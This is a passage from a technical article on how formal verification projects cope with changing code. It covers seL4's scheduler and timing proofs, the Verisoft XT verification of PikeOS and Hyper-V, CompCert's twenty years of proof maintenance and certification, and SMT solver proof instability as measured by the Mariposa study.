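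Developers fixed many MCS bugs in the meantime. In version 12.1.0 they corrected code that used a thread's time budget after detaching it from the thread. In 14.0.0 they fixed a bug on Arm that allowed a thread to be blocked while also waiting in a queue for its budget to refill. Invariants rule out contradictory states of this kind. The notes for 16.0.0 mention several more issues found through the MCS proofs but do not list them.

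The delay is partly due to the size of the change. In 2020 Brecknell ranked features by how easily the proofs could accommodate them as options, and listed mixed criticality and multiple cores as "impossible". Funding was also an obstacle, and a roadmap that Proofcraft presented in 2022 showed money to start the code proof but none to finish it. The seL4 Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* reports that a member company's donation then paid for the framework that organises the theorems about the kernel's roughly 500 C functions. Proofcraft planned to make MCS the default only once all the existing proofs also held for it, so the older scheduler still has the most complete guarantees.

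### How the timing analysis expired

Functional correctness covers what the kernel will do, but not how long it will take. A car's brake controller also needs a firm upper limit on the delay. Researchers calculate this limit by *worst-case execution time* (WCET) analysis of the machine code. They extract a graph of all the paths through the program, then find the largest number of times each loop can repeat and the longest time the processor can take for each instruction, its *latency*. A solver uses the graph and these figures to compute the slowest path. If that path is impossible because it requires a condition to be both true and false, they exclude it and solve again.

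Blackham, Shi and colleagues (2011) carried out the first timing analysis of seL4 in *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel*, using an Armv7 processor and setting the limits of all 56 loops by hand. Sewell, Kam and Heiser (2017) replaced this manual step with proof in *High-Assurance Timing Analysis for a High-Assurance Real-Time OS*, using an Armv6 chip, the i.MX31. They derived loop limits partly from facts already proved about the C code, and used the tools that compare the C code with the machine code to carry those facts over.

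For a system that allows all kernel operations on objects of up to 64 kilobytes, the limit was 6.349 million cycles, or about 11.9 milliseconds at the chip's 532 MHz. For a system that forbids most complex operations after start-up, it was 532,000 cycles, or 1 millisecond. Sewell and colleagues calculated the larger figure as though three slow operations could already be interrupted partway through, a change they had planned but not yet made and verified.

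The method worked well as the code changed. The researchers' annotations in the C source remained usable over several kernel versions, including a patch that altered more than 500 lines. After one update, the tools found all but one of the expected loop limits, and they missed that one because the researchers had forgotten to adjust a build setting.

The analysis failed because of changes outside the kernel. When Arm began making out-of-order processors, it stopped publishing latencies, even for its simpler cores. Without these figures, nobody could calculate a sound limit for newer Arm chips. Chronos, the analysis tool, had also lost its maintainers before the work was finished. Sillitoe and colleagues say the analysis became unusable in about 2017, the year Sewell's paper appeared. On the project's mailing list, Heiser (2021) called the tools "bitrotted" and said he was waiting for someone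 to fund a revival. In 2024, version 13.0.0 dropped support for Armv6 and the i.MX31, so the current kernel no longer runs on the chip for which the limits held.

The 2017 result is still correct for the old kernel on the old chip, but readers can easily mistake it for a current guarantee. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* presents verified time limits for an ARM11 processor, the family that includes the i.MX31's core, on the same page as the 2021 proof for RISC-V machine code.

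Heiser wrote in March 2026 that the group had "re-established" the analysis for open-source RISC-V processors. Four months later, Sillitoe and colleagues described a more limited result. They had adapted another tool, Heptane, to process the whole MCS kernel. The adaptation took a recent graduate five to six months, and a run takes about three hours. Heptane gives a limit of 21 million cycles, but the researchers call the current numbers "fairly meaningless". They used placeholder figures, such as ten repetitions for every loop, and the true loop limits can be far higher. Sewell's team had found some of up to 8,192.

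To obtain real latencies, they are using CVA6, a RISC-V processor with a public design. They simulate each part of the processor to find the longest delay, and try to prove from the design that no input can cause a longer one. They expect to finish this work in early 2027. Loop limits also need more work, because some loops depend on how many tasks a system contains, including those in queues that MCS introduced. Until both parts are done, seL4 has no hard real-time guarantee, although Arm has since resumed publishing latencies for its simpler cores.

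### A confidentiality theorem with an impractical condition

The confidentiality proof was still current, but its conditions were hard for users to meet in practice. The theorem protects *domains*, or groups of threads, from one another. According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), it relies on a scheduler that gives each domain a fixed slice of time in a fixed rotation. The choice of the next domain therefore cannot depend on a secret. Within its slice, a domain can divide the time among its own threads.

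Until 2026, developers had to compile this schedule into the kernel and keep it for as long as the system ran. According to Proofcraft, this forced them to compromise on the length of time slices. A virtual machine needs long slices while it starts up, or it overruns its allotted time, but once the system is in operation, shorter slices let each domain respond quickly to outside events. Developers could use a more flexible scheduler, but then the confidentiality theorem did not apply.

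Proofcraft changed both the kernel and the proof. Since version 15.0.0, released on 31 March 2026, software can load several schedules and switch between them, for example from a start-up phase to normal operation. Each schedule is still fixed in advance. Development kits can also set a schedule when the system starts, instead of requiring a specially compiled kernel. The seL4 Foundation tells existing users to replace their schedule file with start-up code (*seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release*, 2026).

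The theorem still does not cover timing channels, which let a program learn a secret by measuring how long something takes. Researchers had added protection against these channels to an experimental version of seL4 that did not use the domain scheduler. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* nevertheless builds on the domain scheduler to reuse the existing confidentiality proof.

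### Who does the work and who pays for it

The group behind the original proof worked at NICTA, an Australian research institute that later became part of Data61, a division of the national research agency CSIRO. Heiser (2021) announced in May that Data61 had extended the RISC-V proof to machine code, with funding from the company HENSOLDT Cyber. CSIRO withdrew its support that year. The research group, Trustworthy Systems, continued at the University of New South Wales, and several leaders of the verification work had founded Proofcraft that April.

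Proofcraft has since completed the main new proofs, so the work continued after losing its host institution. Having the code and proofs open source since 2014 probably helped. But the work still depends on a small group of experts. June Andronick, who previously led Trustworthy Systems, is chief executive of both Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, according to *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (seL4 Foundation, 2026).

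Funders largely determine which seL4 configurations get proofs. Klein wrote in 2015 that anyone who wanted a new verified feature or platform outside the team's plans would have to pay for it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which began studying seL4 in 2016, supported the proofs for 64-bit Arm. DARPA, the US defence research agency, is paying to port the MCS proof to that architecture through its PROVERS programme, which also supports LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4. Germany's Cyberagentur, a government cybersecurity research agency, funds the multicore proofs and the revival of the timing analysis, which had gone without a sponsor for years.

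## Verisoft XT: following a changing product or freezing one version

The seL4 developers wrote their kernel with a proof in mind and could hold back changes until the verification team was ready. Software companies seldom work this way. Verisoft XT, a German research project from 2007 to 2010, tried to verify two commercial products while their makers were still developing them.

The earlier Verisoft project avoided this problem by building its own computer system, from the processor to an email program. Bormer (2014), in *Advancing Deductive Program-Level Verification for Real-World Application*, recalls that the proofs succeeded but the email program's display updated too slowly for practical use. The developers had simplified some of the code to make it easier to verify, which made it slower. For Verisoft XT, they chose software that customers already used.

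One of the products was PikeOS, a microkernel made by the company SYSGO. It keeps several operating systems apart on one computer, for example in an aircraft, and has fewer than 10,000 lines of code. The other was Hyper-V, which Microsoft uses to divide one physical computer into several virtual ones. *VCC* (Cohen, Dahlweid and colleagues, 2009) puts Hyper-V's size at 100,000 lines of C and 5,000 of assembly code, although an undated Microsoft Research project page, also titled *VCC*, gives a total of about 60,000. Neither verification team could rewrite the code to suit the proof.

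### Specifications inside the source code

The seL4 proofs are in separate files from the C code. Verisoft XT used VCC, a tool developed during the project, in which engineers write the specification in the C files as *annotations*. These don't affect ordinary compilation. A function's main annotation is its *contract*. Its precondition states what must be true when the program calls the function, and its postcondition states what is true when the function returns.

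*Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (Baumann, Beckert and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a function that finds the smallest number in a list. The precondition is that the list has at least one entry. The postcondition is that the result is in the list and is no greater than any number in it.

VCC translates each annotated function into logical formulas and passes them to the SMT solver Z3. When one function calls another, VCC uses only the called function's contract, not its code. Programmers can therefore change a function's code without affecting its callers, as long as the contract still holds. As in Dafny, there is no separate proof script to repair. Engineers can guide the solver's search only through the annotations, which therefore have to serve as both specification and proof script.

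Suppose the gate program has a function that returns the number of free places, with a postcondition that the result is between 0 and 50. A programmer changes the function to return −1 when the sensor fails. VCC rejects the new version, so an engineer widens the postcondition to allow −1. VCC must then recheck every function that relies on this contract. One of them shows the number on a display outside the door, and its contract requires that the display never show more than 50. The function stores the result in a byte that cannot hold negative numbers, so −1 becomes 255 and this proof fails too. Another function returns the number to its own callers, so its contract must also allow −1, and VCC must recheck those callers.

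Baumann and colleagues call such specifications "entangled". They were common in PikeOS, where many small functions work on the same large data structures. The annotations were also long, with five lines for each line of code in parts of the memory manager.

Some annotations state requirements, while others only help the solver. When the code changes, engineers may rewrite or delete the helpers, but they must leave the requirements alone. VCC has no notation to tell the two apart. Bormer gives the example of a small PikeOS function that restores an interrupt setting. Its contract is a helper, because it only repeats what the code does and user programs never call the function directly, but nothing marks it as one. An engineer trying to get a proof accepted could just as easily weaken a requirement by mistake, much as the safety theorem for the water tanks lost most of its content during repairs.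 Baumann and colleagues suggest keeping requirements in the header files, which declare a program's functions, and helpers in the files that contain the code.

### Tracking the product, then freezing it

Baumann and colleagues describe two ways to verify a product that keeps changing. The team can *track* the product by copying every change into the version it is verifying. Some proofs still work after a small change, but the team generally has to adapt annotations and proofs each time. The advantage is that the verified code stays close to what customers run, and an update may even make the code easier to specify. The team can instead *freeze* one version and verify that. To prove something about the current product, it must still transfer all the annotations to the new code in "one big leap" at the end.

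The PikeOS team began by updating its proofs as the code changed. This took time away from new proofs, so the team later froze the code it was verifying. Baumann and colleagues describe the lost time but don't give hours. Neither their account of the freeze nor Bormer's mentions that anyone later updated the proofs to match a newer version. The results therefore apply to the frozen version and may not hold for later releases.

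Which strategy takes less work depends on how the product changes. If its developers rewrite a function ten times in two years, a team that tracks the product may have to repair the proof ten times, whereas a team that freezes one version has to repair it once. But the second team faces all ten changes together when it finally moves its proof to the current version, and when the proof fails, its engineers must work out which change is responsible. The team may also have verified functions that no longer exist. Until it completes the move, it has no proof about the current product.

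PikeOS was fairly easy to follow. SYSGO kept the interface stable because customers were already using PikeOS in safety-critical systems, so the requirements stayed the same while the code changed.

The verification tool, VCC, also changed. Its developers replaced a memory model that divided memory into regions with one that records who owns each piece of data. The PikeOS team was early enough in its work to translate its existing annotations promptly. It had also started with functions that depended on little other code, partly to limit this kind of work. In late 2008, VCC's developers adopted a method so different from earlier ones that the Hyper-V team had to start annotating from scratch, for reasons unrelated to any change in Hyper-V.

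After each update, the PikeOS team used a *regression harness*, a program that reruns old checks, to see which finished proofs were still valid and which they had to redo. After the freeze, such a harness can detect proofs broken by changes to the annotations or to VCC, but it cannot show how far the product has diverged from the frozen copy.

Rerunning the checks takes much less time than repairing them. VCC took about 25 seconds on average to check a Hyper-V function, so one computer could recheck 350 of them in about two and a half hours. Some functions took much longer, and one successful proof originally took 50,000 seconds, or nearly 14 hours. Cohen and colleagues found that engineers became less productive once a check took more than a minute.

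### How much the project verified

By June 2009, fourteen engineers were working on Hyper-V. Since the previous November, the team had added about 13,500 lines of annotations and verified some 350 functions, or about 20% of the code. At that pace, the rest would have taken another 28 months, until autumn 2011, but the project ended in 2010. According to a later paper that Bormer quotes, the team had by then verified "crucial and tricky portions" of the product. Cohen and colleagues had hoped that Microsoft's own developers would eventually take over the annotations and keep them up to date with the code.

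The PikeOS team verified parts of the memory manager and scheduler, along with many helper functions. Together these came to several thousand lines, including annotations. If the memory manager's ratio of code to annotations was typical, only about a sixth of those lines were kernel code. Bormer says the team lacked the resources to verify the whole kernel.

So neither effort produced a proof of a complete product, and changes to the code don't fully explain why. Hyper-V was very large, and both teams were learning to use VCC while it was still under development. Baumann and colleagues concluded that VCC was powerful enough for such kernels, and that the bottleneck was now writing the specifications.

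### The objection of 1979

Critics had predicted trouble with changing software long before Verisoft XT. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that program verification was bound to fail. Their best-known argument is that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, simplify it and use it in their own work. They thought nobody would do this with a 20,000-line proof about a 300-line program.

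They also argued that software changes too much. Supporters of verification hoped to prove small algorithms first and then combine the results into proofs of large systems. De Millo and colleagues replied that algorithms and real systems are different in kind. An algorithm's specification can stay the same for centuries, whereas a real system's specification changes daily or even hourly. Programs are also "discontinuous", in that changing one line can ruin a large system, while a much bigger change may have no visible effect. De Millo and colleagues therefore saw no reason to expect that a modified program would be easier to verify than the original, or that a proof would carry over to a program that differed by one line. They wrote that a sufficiently fanatical researcher might spend two or three years on a verification, but only with an assurance that the software would stay the same.

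PikeOS contradicts part of this. Its requirements did not change daily, and some of its proofs survived updates to the code. A regression harness would have been pointless if no proofs ever carried over. Proofs can carry over partly because contracts limit how far the effects of a change spread. The seL4 figures are clearer evidence, since small optimisations took days to re-verify and the original proof had taken years.

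De Millo and colleagues also predicted that an automatic verifier would never accept a real-life program. VCC accepted hundreds of functions from a commercial product, but not the whole product.

Their practical prediction was more accurate. Verisoft XT lasted three years, and the PikeOS team did need the software to stay the same, so it froze its own copy. Donaldson (2026), who worked on formal methods for twelve years before turning mainly to software testing, cites seL4's reply capabilities as an example of the same problem. He adds that the objection would be much weaker if language models could update proofs largely automatically as the code changes.

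They also argue that a proof that a program meets its specification is valuable only if people wrote the two independently. In practice, developers revise each in light of the other. Baumann and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. They write that reading the code is a practical way to draft annotations but risks copying the code's mistakes into the specification. During maintenance, an engineer who updates a contract by looking at what the new code does takes the same risk each time.

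A later comment on *Letter to the Editor*, a 1979 reply in the same journal, credits De Millo and colleagues with excellent observations but disputes some of their conclusions. According to the comment, they presented a false choice between sensible engineering without any verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only its most naive supporters wanted.

### What practitioners said in 2025

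Practitioners still worry about changing code. For their 2025 study, Brugger and colleagues approached 56 people with experience of verification and interviewed 30 of them, from 17 institutions. Twenty-one worked in the academic or public sector and nine in industry, but 27 of the interviews dealt at least partly with industrial projects. Each interview took about an hour and followed prepared questions, with room for follow-ups. The researchers excluded one interview because the participant lacked relevant experience. They used thematic analysis on the other 29 transcripts, labelling passages by topic and grouping the labels into broader themes.

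The interview study reports a consensus that verification should target "frozen" code instead of software that is still evolving, but its figures do not establish one. Proof maintenance came up in 12 of the 29 interviews, and only four participants said that verification suits code that changes little. The others may well have agreed, but nobody asked them directly. The sample may also lean towards optimism about verification, because the researchers recruited mainly through professional contacts and 17 of the 30 participants helped develop tools that they used.

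The study also recommends starting verification early in development, when the code changes most. Brugger and colleagues acknowledge the contradiction and advise teams to look for a balance. Early verification exposes faults sooner and lets programmers structure the code to suit the proof, but each later design change may require redoing part of the proof.

### Freezing and security updates

For a system that needs security updates, it matters whether the team freezes the product or only the copy it is verifying. If it freezes the product, the proof still applies to what customers run, but they receive no updates. Bormer mentions Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used cryptographic library OpenSSL that could expose sensitive data and went unnoticed for two years until 2014. Once such a flaw is public, attackers can exploit every copy that still contains it. A proof does not rule out every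 flaw of this kind, as the cache fault in seL4 showed. An operator who waits for someone to re-verify the corrected version has to keep running one with a known flaw.

If the team freezes only its own copy, as the PikeOS team did, customers get their updates but the proof gradually stops describing their software. Suppose each monthly update changes 1% of the functions, chosen at random. After three years, the share of functions that differ from the frozen copy is

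1 − 0.99³⁶ ≈ 0.30

or about 30%. Real updates tend to affect the same functions repeatedly, which would lower this figure. On the other hand, a change to one shared data structure can undermine the proofs of many functions whose own code is still the same.

A team can limit the problem by verifying only a small critical core that seldom needs updates and letting the rest of the system change. Brugger and colleagues recommend concentrating on critical components. But the core's proof depends on assumptions about the unverified code around it. People usually check these assumptions only by review and testing, and a security update to the surrounding code can make them false.

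## CompCert: twenty years of changes to a verified compiler

Neither Verisoft XT team ended up with a proof that covered a whole product. CompCert, a C compiler for PowerPC, ARM, x86 and RISC-V processors, has had a proof covering the translation from C to assembly since its first public release in 2008. Its developers have maintained that proof through 47 releases, including minor ones, up to version 3.17 in February 2026. For the gate program, we had to assume that the compiler was faithful (A1), but a CompCert user can replace most of that assumption with a theorem.

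### What the theorem covers

The theorem concerns observable behaviour, such as input and output. Definitions in Rocq specify which behaviours each language allows, and C sometimes allows more than one. For example, C does not specify which function runs first in `f() + g()`. If `f` prints A and `g` prints B, the compiled program may print AB or BA, but nothing else.

The guarantee mostly lapses if the source program has undefined behaviour, such as division by zero. According to the release notes of CompCert (2025), a stronger theorem in version 1.9 (2011) ensures that the compiled program at least completes the input and output that came before the error. Version 2.7 (2016) extended the theorem again, bringing it closer to ordinary practice, in which programmers compile a program's files separately and then link them.

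The proof doesn't cover several parts of the compiler. Before the verified passes, unverified code expands abbreviations in the C text and adds type information. After the verified passes, an ordinary assembler and linker turn the assembly code into an executable. Programmers can also insert their own assembly instructions, but when CompCert introduced this option in 2013, its proof assumed that such instructions don't change the processor's state.

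To make CompCert a runnable program, Rocq translates the verified functions into OCaml, another programming language, and the OCaml compiler combines them with handwritten code. Monniaux and Boulmé therefore include the translator and OCaml in the trusted base. They note that the translator has had little testing, since CompCert may be its only major user, but they know of no translator bug that could have made CompCert produce wrong code. They also cite an average of one critical bug a year in Rocq. For such a bug to affect CompCert, Rocq would have to accept a false proof by accident, and the resulting fault would have to be rare enough for tests to miss. They consider this highly unlikely.

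### Redesigning the memory model

Almost every part of the proof depends on the *memory model*, which defines what happens when a program reserves, reads, writes or frees memory. Leroy and Blazy presented the first version in *Formal Verification of a C-like Memory Model* (2008) and used it to prove three compiler passes correct. In this model, memory consists of separate blocks, and a pointer is a block together with an offset from the start of that block.

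Xavier Leroy, Andrew Appel, Sandrine Blazy and Gordon Stewart explain in *The CompCert Memory Model* why they replaced this version. One reason was that it did not represent the individual bytes of a number. Most current processors store the four-byte floating-point number 1.0 as the bytes 0, 0, 128 and 63. A program that reads those bytes as an integer gets 1,065,353,216, but the old model gave the result "undefined". Similarly, if a routine copied an array of integers one byte at a time, the model filled the destination with undefined values, although the real program worked.

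The old model was also too permissive. Freeing a block always succeeded, even if the program had already freed it, and the model had no way to mark a constant as read-only. A late change to the rule for comparing pointers turned out to be unsound.

The new model changed several definitions:

- Each byte now holds a number from 0 to 255, a numbered piece of a pointer, or "undefined". Reading a number back gives the original value, cut down to the size of the storage. If a program stores 300 in one unsigned byte, it reads back 300 − 256 = 44.
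- Each byte also has a permission. From weakest to strongest, these allow the program to compare pointers to the byte, read it, write it and free it, and each permission includes the weaker ones.
- A location used to be valid if its offset lay between the block's lower and upper bounds. The new model has no such bounds, and a location is valid if it has at least the weakest permission.
- Freeing memory can now fail, and there are new operations for copying bytes and lowering permissions.

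The designers had to keep one feature of the old model, because several compiler passes move data around. Suppose the source program has variables `x` and `y` in blocks 5 and 6, and a loop counter in block 7. The compiler might pack `x` and `y` into a single block, number 9, and keep the counter in a processor register. A *memory injection* is a function *F* that records such a move:

*F*(5) = (9, 0), *F*(6) = (9, 4), *F*(7) = none

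In the first version, memory before and after the pass matched if, for every block *b* with *F*(*b*) = (*b*′, *δ*), whenever reading *b* at offset *i* gave a value, reading *b*′ at *i* + *δ* gave the corresponding value. The proofs of these passes relied on lemmas showing that reserving, writing and freeing memory preserve such a match. Changing what a byte contains, or when an operation succeeds, meant proving these lemmas again.

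Leroy merged the redesign into the main version on 7 March 2010, in the commit *Merge of the newmem and newextcalls branches*. The merge changed 76 files, adding 10,378 lines and deleting 6,210. Three new files totaling 4,891 lines replaced the old memory model, which had 2,887. This replacement accounts for 47% of all added and deleted lines. Another 15% were in the proof of the pass that at the time moved local variables out of memory, and 10% were in the file that defines how global variables are set up.

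Elsewhere the merge often changed little. In 15 files it replaced only one line, in most cases presumably the line that loads the memory model under its new name. Proofs that used only general facts about memory could probably stay unchanged as long as those facts still held. In seL4, by contrast, the team had to prove a changed invariant again for the whole kernel.

The line counts are only a rough measure of the work. Text that moved from an old file to a new one counts as both deleted and added, and the merge also included separate work on calls to external functions. The repository does not record working time, so we cannot compare the effort with seL4's person-months.

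When the new model came out in version 1.7, the compiler's own proofs did not yet use the permissions. The designers had added them partly for the Verified Software Toolchain, a Princeton project for proving C programs correct, including multithreaded ones. They had to revise the model again as the toolchain's needs became clearer. Version 1.11 (2012) gave each byte a maximum permission as well as a current one, and version 2.0 (2013) strengthened the conditions on injections.

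The new model still treats pointers as abstract, so it cannot describe programs that manipulate a pointer's individual bits. *CompCertS* presents a separate version of the compiler that supports such programs and also models running out of memory, which again required a substantial proof. The byte is also too coarse a unit for some programs. As of version 3.10, the model still treated the result as undefined if a program wrote to a few bits of an uninitialised variable.

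### New processors, optimisations and versions of Rocq

CompCert's first public release produced code for PowerPC. The table shows the main targets added since, with details from the release notes.

| New target | Version and date | Preparation or limits |
|---|---|---|
| ARM, 32-bit | 1.4, April 2009 | developers separated out processor-specific parts; "still experimental" |
| x86, 32-bit | 1.8, September 2010 | code about 75% as fast as GCC's at its first optimisation level |
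| x86, 64-bit | 3.0, February 2017 | general support for 64-bit pointers; some incompatibilities with other compilers' code |
| RISC-V, 32- and 64-bit | 3.1, August 2017 | not stated |
| ARM, 64-bit | 3.6, September 2019 | not stated |

Version 3.0 added general support for 64-bit processors. The developers had prepared for this seven months earlier, in version 2.7, by revising one pass and its proof so that they could later extend the pass to 64-bit registers. With the general support in place, they added RISC-V about six months after version 3.0. They have also dropped targets, such as PowerPC Macs in 2013. Version 3.0 accidentally removed support for a 32-bit Windows environment, which the developers restored almost a year later.

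New optimisations usually need new proofs, but the developers avoided most of this work for register allocation. A processor has only a few registers, so the compiler must decide which variables to keep in them. Since version 2.0, an unverified OCaml program has proposed an allocation, and a verified checker has compared the code before and after allocation. If the proposal would change the program's meaning, compilation fails. The proof covers only the checker, so programmers can improve how the allocator chooses registers without changing the proof.

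Monniaux and Boulmé show a subtle weakness in this arrangement. Rocq treats the allocator as a mathematical function, which always gives the same result for the same input, but an OCaml program can keep a counter and return something different each time. They construct a small example in which Rocq proves that two calls give equal results, but the results differ when the program runs. CompCert's allocator does keep a few variables between calls, but this would cause an error only if other code called it twice on the same input and relied on getting the same answer.

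New versions of Rocq have required regular but mostly small adjustments to CompCert. The developers released CompCert 1.4.1, 1.12.1 and 3.0.1 solely to support a newer Rocq, with 3.0.1 coming four days after 3.0. Later releases support a range of Rocq versions, so users need not upgrade CompCert and Rocq at the same time. The developers have also replaced proof commands that Rocq was phasing out, and in 2023 they adjusted some proof scripts to prepare for future Rocq versions. CompCert 3.17 supports Rocq 9.1.

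### Where the bugs were

Version 1.7 allows an unusually direct comparison between verified and unverified code. It introduced both the new memory model and a new unverified program that checks and simplifies C code before the verified passes. Version 1.7.1, released 13 days later, fixed five bugs, all in the unverified program.

Random testing showed a similar pattern. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang and colleagues, 2011) presented Csmith, which generates random C programs, compiles them with several compilers and compares the results. In CompCert, it found wrong-code bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes. Testing cannot rule out bugs in those passes, but Csmith found optimisation bugs in other compilers, so it was capable of detecting them.

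The developers have gradually extended the proof to places where bugs kept appearing. For example, CompCert originally handled bit fields, which let programmers pack several small numbers into one machine word, through an unverified rewrite of the source code. At least eight releases between 2010 and 2021 fixed bugs in how it handled them, including wrong code for some unions (variables that share the same memory). In version 3.10 (November 2021), the developers defined bit fields formally and proved their translation correct. They had already verified the parser in 2014 and a type-checker in 2015.

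CompCert's proof assumes the definitions of C and assembly, so it cannot rule out errors in them. Version 3.5 (2019) corrected two such errors, one about how PowerPC uses register 0 in certain memory accesses and one about how x86 records the result of comparing floating-point numbers. In both cases, according to CompCert's release notes, the generated code was correct but "was proved correct against the wrong specification". Tests of the compiled programs would therefore not have revealed the errors.

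The definition of C also had gaps. Until version 1.9, it gave no meaning to calling a function through a pointer, a common technique in C, so the theorem guaranteed almost nothing about programs that did this. Brian Campbell reported this gap and one other. He had also suggested turning the definition into a program that runs C code directly, and version 1.9 included such a program. Users can now test the definition by checking whether a C program behaves as they expect.

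Even a deliberate restriction in CompCert's definition of C can cause problems when programmers rely on something it excludes. The definition gives no meaning to comparing a variable's address with a fixed number, but some low-level programs do this. In version 3.2, the developers made an optimisation more cautious about such comparisons, although the theorem did not require it. Different verified projects may also define C differently, which is one reason seL4's developers check the machine code that GCC produces instead of relying on CompCert.

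Recent bugs fit the earlier pattern. NewReleases' *github AbsInt/CompCert v3.17* lists four groups of fixes: two in the unverified handling of C source code, one in a warning option, and one for memory instructions in a form that 64-bit ARM processors don't support. But release notes don't always identify the faulty component, so they can't give an exact count of bugs inside and outside the proof.

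### Commercial maintenance and certification

The public version of CompCert is licensed only for non-commercial use, according to the introduction to its source code. In 2014, the German company AbsInt agreed with Inria, the French research institute that holds the rights, to sell and support a commercial version. AbsInt's *CompCert changelog* shows new releases about every six months, with new diagnostics, new options and improvements for particular processors.

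Commercial users also needed evidence about assembly and linking, which CompCert's proof does not cover. In 2012, CompCert's developers added a tool that detects assembler and linker errors by comparing the finished executable with the compiler's assembly code. It worked only for PowerPC, and AbsInt's Valex replaced it in 2015. AbsInt's *CompCert release 17.10* records that in 2017 the company added a kit to help customers qualify Valex under safety standards for cars and aircraft. AbsInt's *CompCert release 18.04* extended Valex and the kit to ARM, nine years after the compiler first supported that architecture. A new target can therefore have a verified compiler long before it has all the evidence that certification requires.

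In March 2026, 18 years after CompCert's first public release, the project announced on its news page that the compiler had been qualified for a new flight computer in ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. For the first time, a manufacturer could count the use of a compiler towards the certification of critical aircraft software under DO-178C, the main standard for such software, and its companion standards on formal methods and tool qualification. AbsInt carried out the qualification with guidance from Airbus, and the project describes it as "a huge effort".

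## Six solver-based projects: what happens when the solver is upgraded

CompCert's developers could usually adapt to a new version of Rocq by editing a few proof scripts. In Dafny and a similar language, F*, an SMT solver has to find most of the proof again on every run. A new version of the solver may search in a different order and fail to find a proof, even if the program hasn't changed.

### From a program to a query

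For each procedure, Dafny or F* generates a *query*, a list of logical statements that includes the negation of what the programmer wants to prove. The solver checks whether the statements can all be true together. If it shows that they cannot, there is no counterexample and the proof is complete.

For the gate's *enter* operation, let *n*′ be the number on record afterwards. The query to check the invariant would be:

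- 0 ≤ *n* ≤ 50
- *n*′ = *n* + 1 if *n* < 50, and *n*′ = *n* otherwise
- it is false that 0 ≤ *n*′ ≤ 50

The solver goes through the same two cases as the proof on paper, *n* < 50 and *n* = 50. Both contradict the last line, so *enter* preserves the invariant.

Real queries are much longer because they include *axioms*, which are facts about numbers, lists, the programming language and the program's other procedures. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Verus, a similar tool for Rust programs. A function of about 15 lines finds an upper bound for the numbers in a list, and the query for its loop invariant has about 6,000 lines.

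Many of these statements begin with "for every". The invariant in the Verus example is that, for every position *j* the loop has already visited, the entry at *j* is no greater than the bound. Such a statement has one instance for each integer, so the solver cannot try them all. Verification tools therefore attach a *pattern* to it, here "the entry at *j*", and the solver creates an instance only when it finds a matching expression. The solver returns "unknown" if it creates too few instances and runs out of time if it creates too many.

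### Why names and order matter

Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2025), in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, reduced one kind of failure to two statements about properties A and B:

- A(0) or B(0) is true.
- For every *x*, A(*x*) and B(*x*) are both false. (The pattern is A(*x*).)

Setting *x* to 0 gives an immediate contradiction, but Z3 creates this instance only if A(0) is relevant to its search, which depends on its first guess. If Z3 first guesses that A(0) is true, or that B(0) is false, which forces A(0) to be true, it creates the instance and finds the contradiction. If it first guesses that A(0) is false, then B(0) must be true, which is enough to satisfy the first statement. Z3 then ignores A(0) to save time, never creates the instance and returns "unknown". Guessing that B(0) is true has the same result. With random guesses, the query succeeds exactly half the time, which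 Cebeci and colleagues confirmed by logging Z3's decisions.

Names can affect the order of the guesses. Z3 sorts the parts of a *disjunction* (an "or" statement) partly by name, and Dafny sets an option that makes Z3 work through them from left to right. One Dafny query succeeded with every random seed under its original names, but failed with every seed after Dafny replaced the names with standard ones.

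This is proof instability. When a query fails, the solver often returns the same answer whether the program has a real fault or the search went wrong, so a developer has to investigate.

### How the Mariposa study measured instability

*Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) measured the problem on 17,043 queries from six finished projects. These include two versions each of Komodo, a security monitor that isolates programs from one another, and VeriBetrKV, a storage system. The other two projects are DICE*, which checks a device's software as it starts up, and vWasm, a compiler that confines untrusted web code.

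The researchers shuffled each query's statements, renamed its symbols or gave the solver a different random seed, none of which affects the query's meaning. The first two changes correspond to everyday edits, such as moving a procedure or renaming a variable. The researchers made 60 variants with each method and gave Z3 up to 60 seconds per variant.

A query counts as *unsolvable* if fewer than 5% of all possible variants would succeed, *stable* if at least 95% would, and *unstable* otherwise. Nobody can run all the variants, since even 100 statements can be arranged in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways, so the researchers estimated the share from their sample with a statistical test. They also counted a query as unstable if the three methods gave different results. They did not count a query as unstable if its successful runs averaged 48 seconds or more, because the failures might then only reflect the time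 limit.

A short calculation shows why 60 variants are enough for the clear cases. If the true success rate were below 95%, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be less than

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or under 5%. Sixty successes therefore support the label "stable" with 95% confidence. By the same reasoning, 60 failures support the label "unsolvable".

The table shows the results for Z3 4.12.1, the newest version at the time. The last column gives the number of queries that were also unstable under the Z3 version the project's developers had used.

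| Project | Queries | Unstable under Z3 4.12.1 | Also unstable under the original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo, in Dafny | 2,054 | 103 (5.0%) | 8 |
| VeriBetrKV, second version, in Dafny | 5,600 | 175 (3.1%) | 22 |
| VeriBetrKV, first version, in Dafny | 5,325 | 155 (2.9%) | 25 |
| DICE*, in F* | 1,536 | 12 (0.8%) | 3 |
| Komodo, in Serval | 773 | 4 (0.5%) | 2 |
| vWasm, in F* | 1,755 | 4 (0.2%) | 0 |

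Just over 2.6% of the queries (453) were unstable. Only 60 of them had been unstable under the original solver, so most of the instability appeared when the researchers changed the solver version.

Raising the time limit to 150 seconds made more queries solvable, but the unstable share stayed about the same. Shuffling alone revealed 36.9% of the unstable queries in the Dafny version of Komodo, while new random seeds alone revealed only 3.9%. For years, the built-in stability checks in Dafny and F* varied only the seed, so they would have missed many of these queries.

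The study probably underestimates what developers experience. It used finished projects, whose developers had usually already repaired the worst cases.

### Two small changes to Z3

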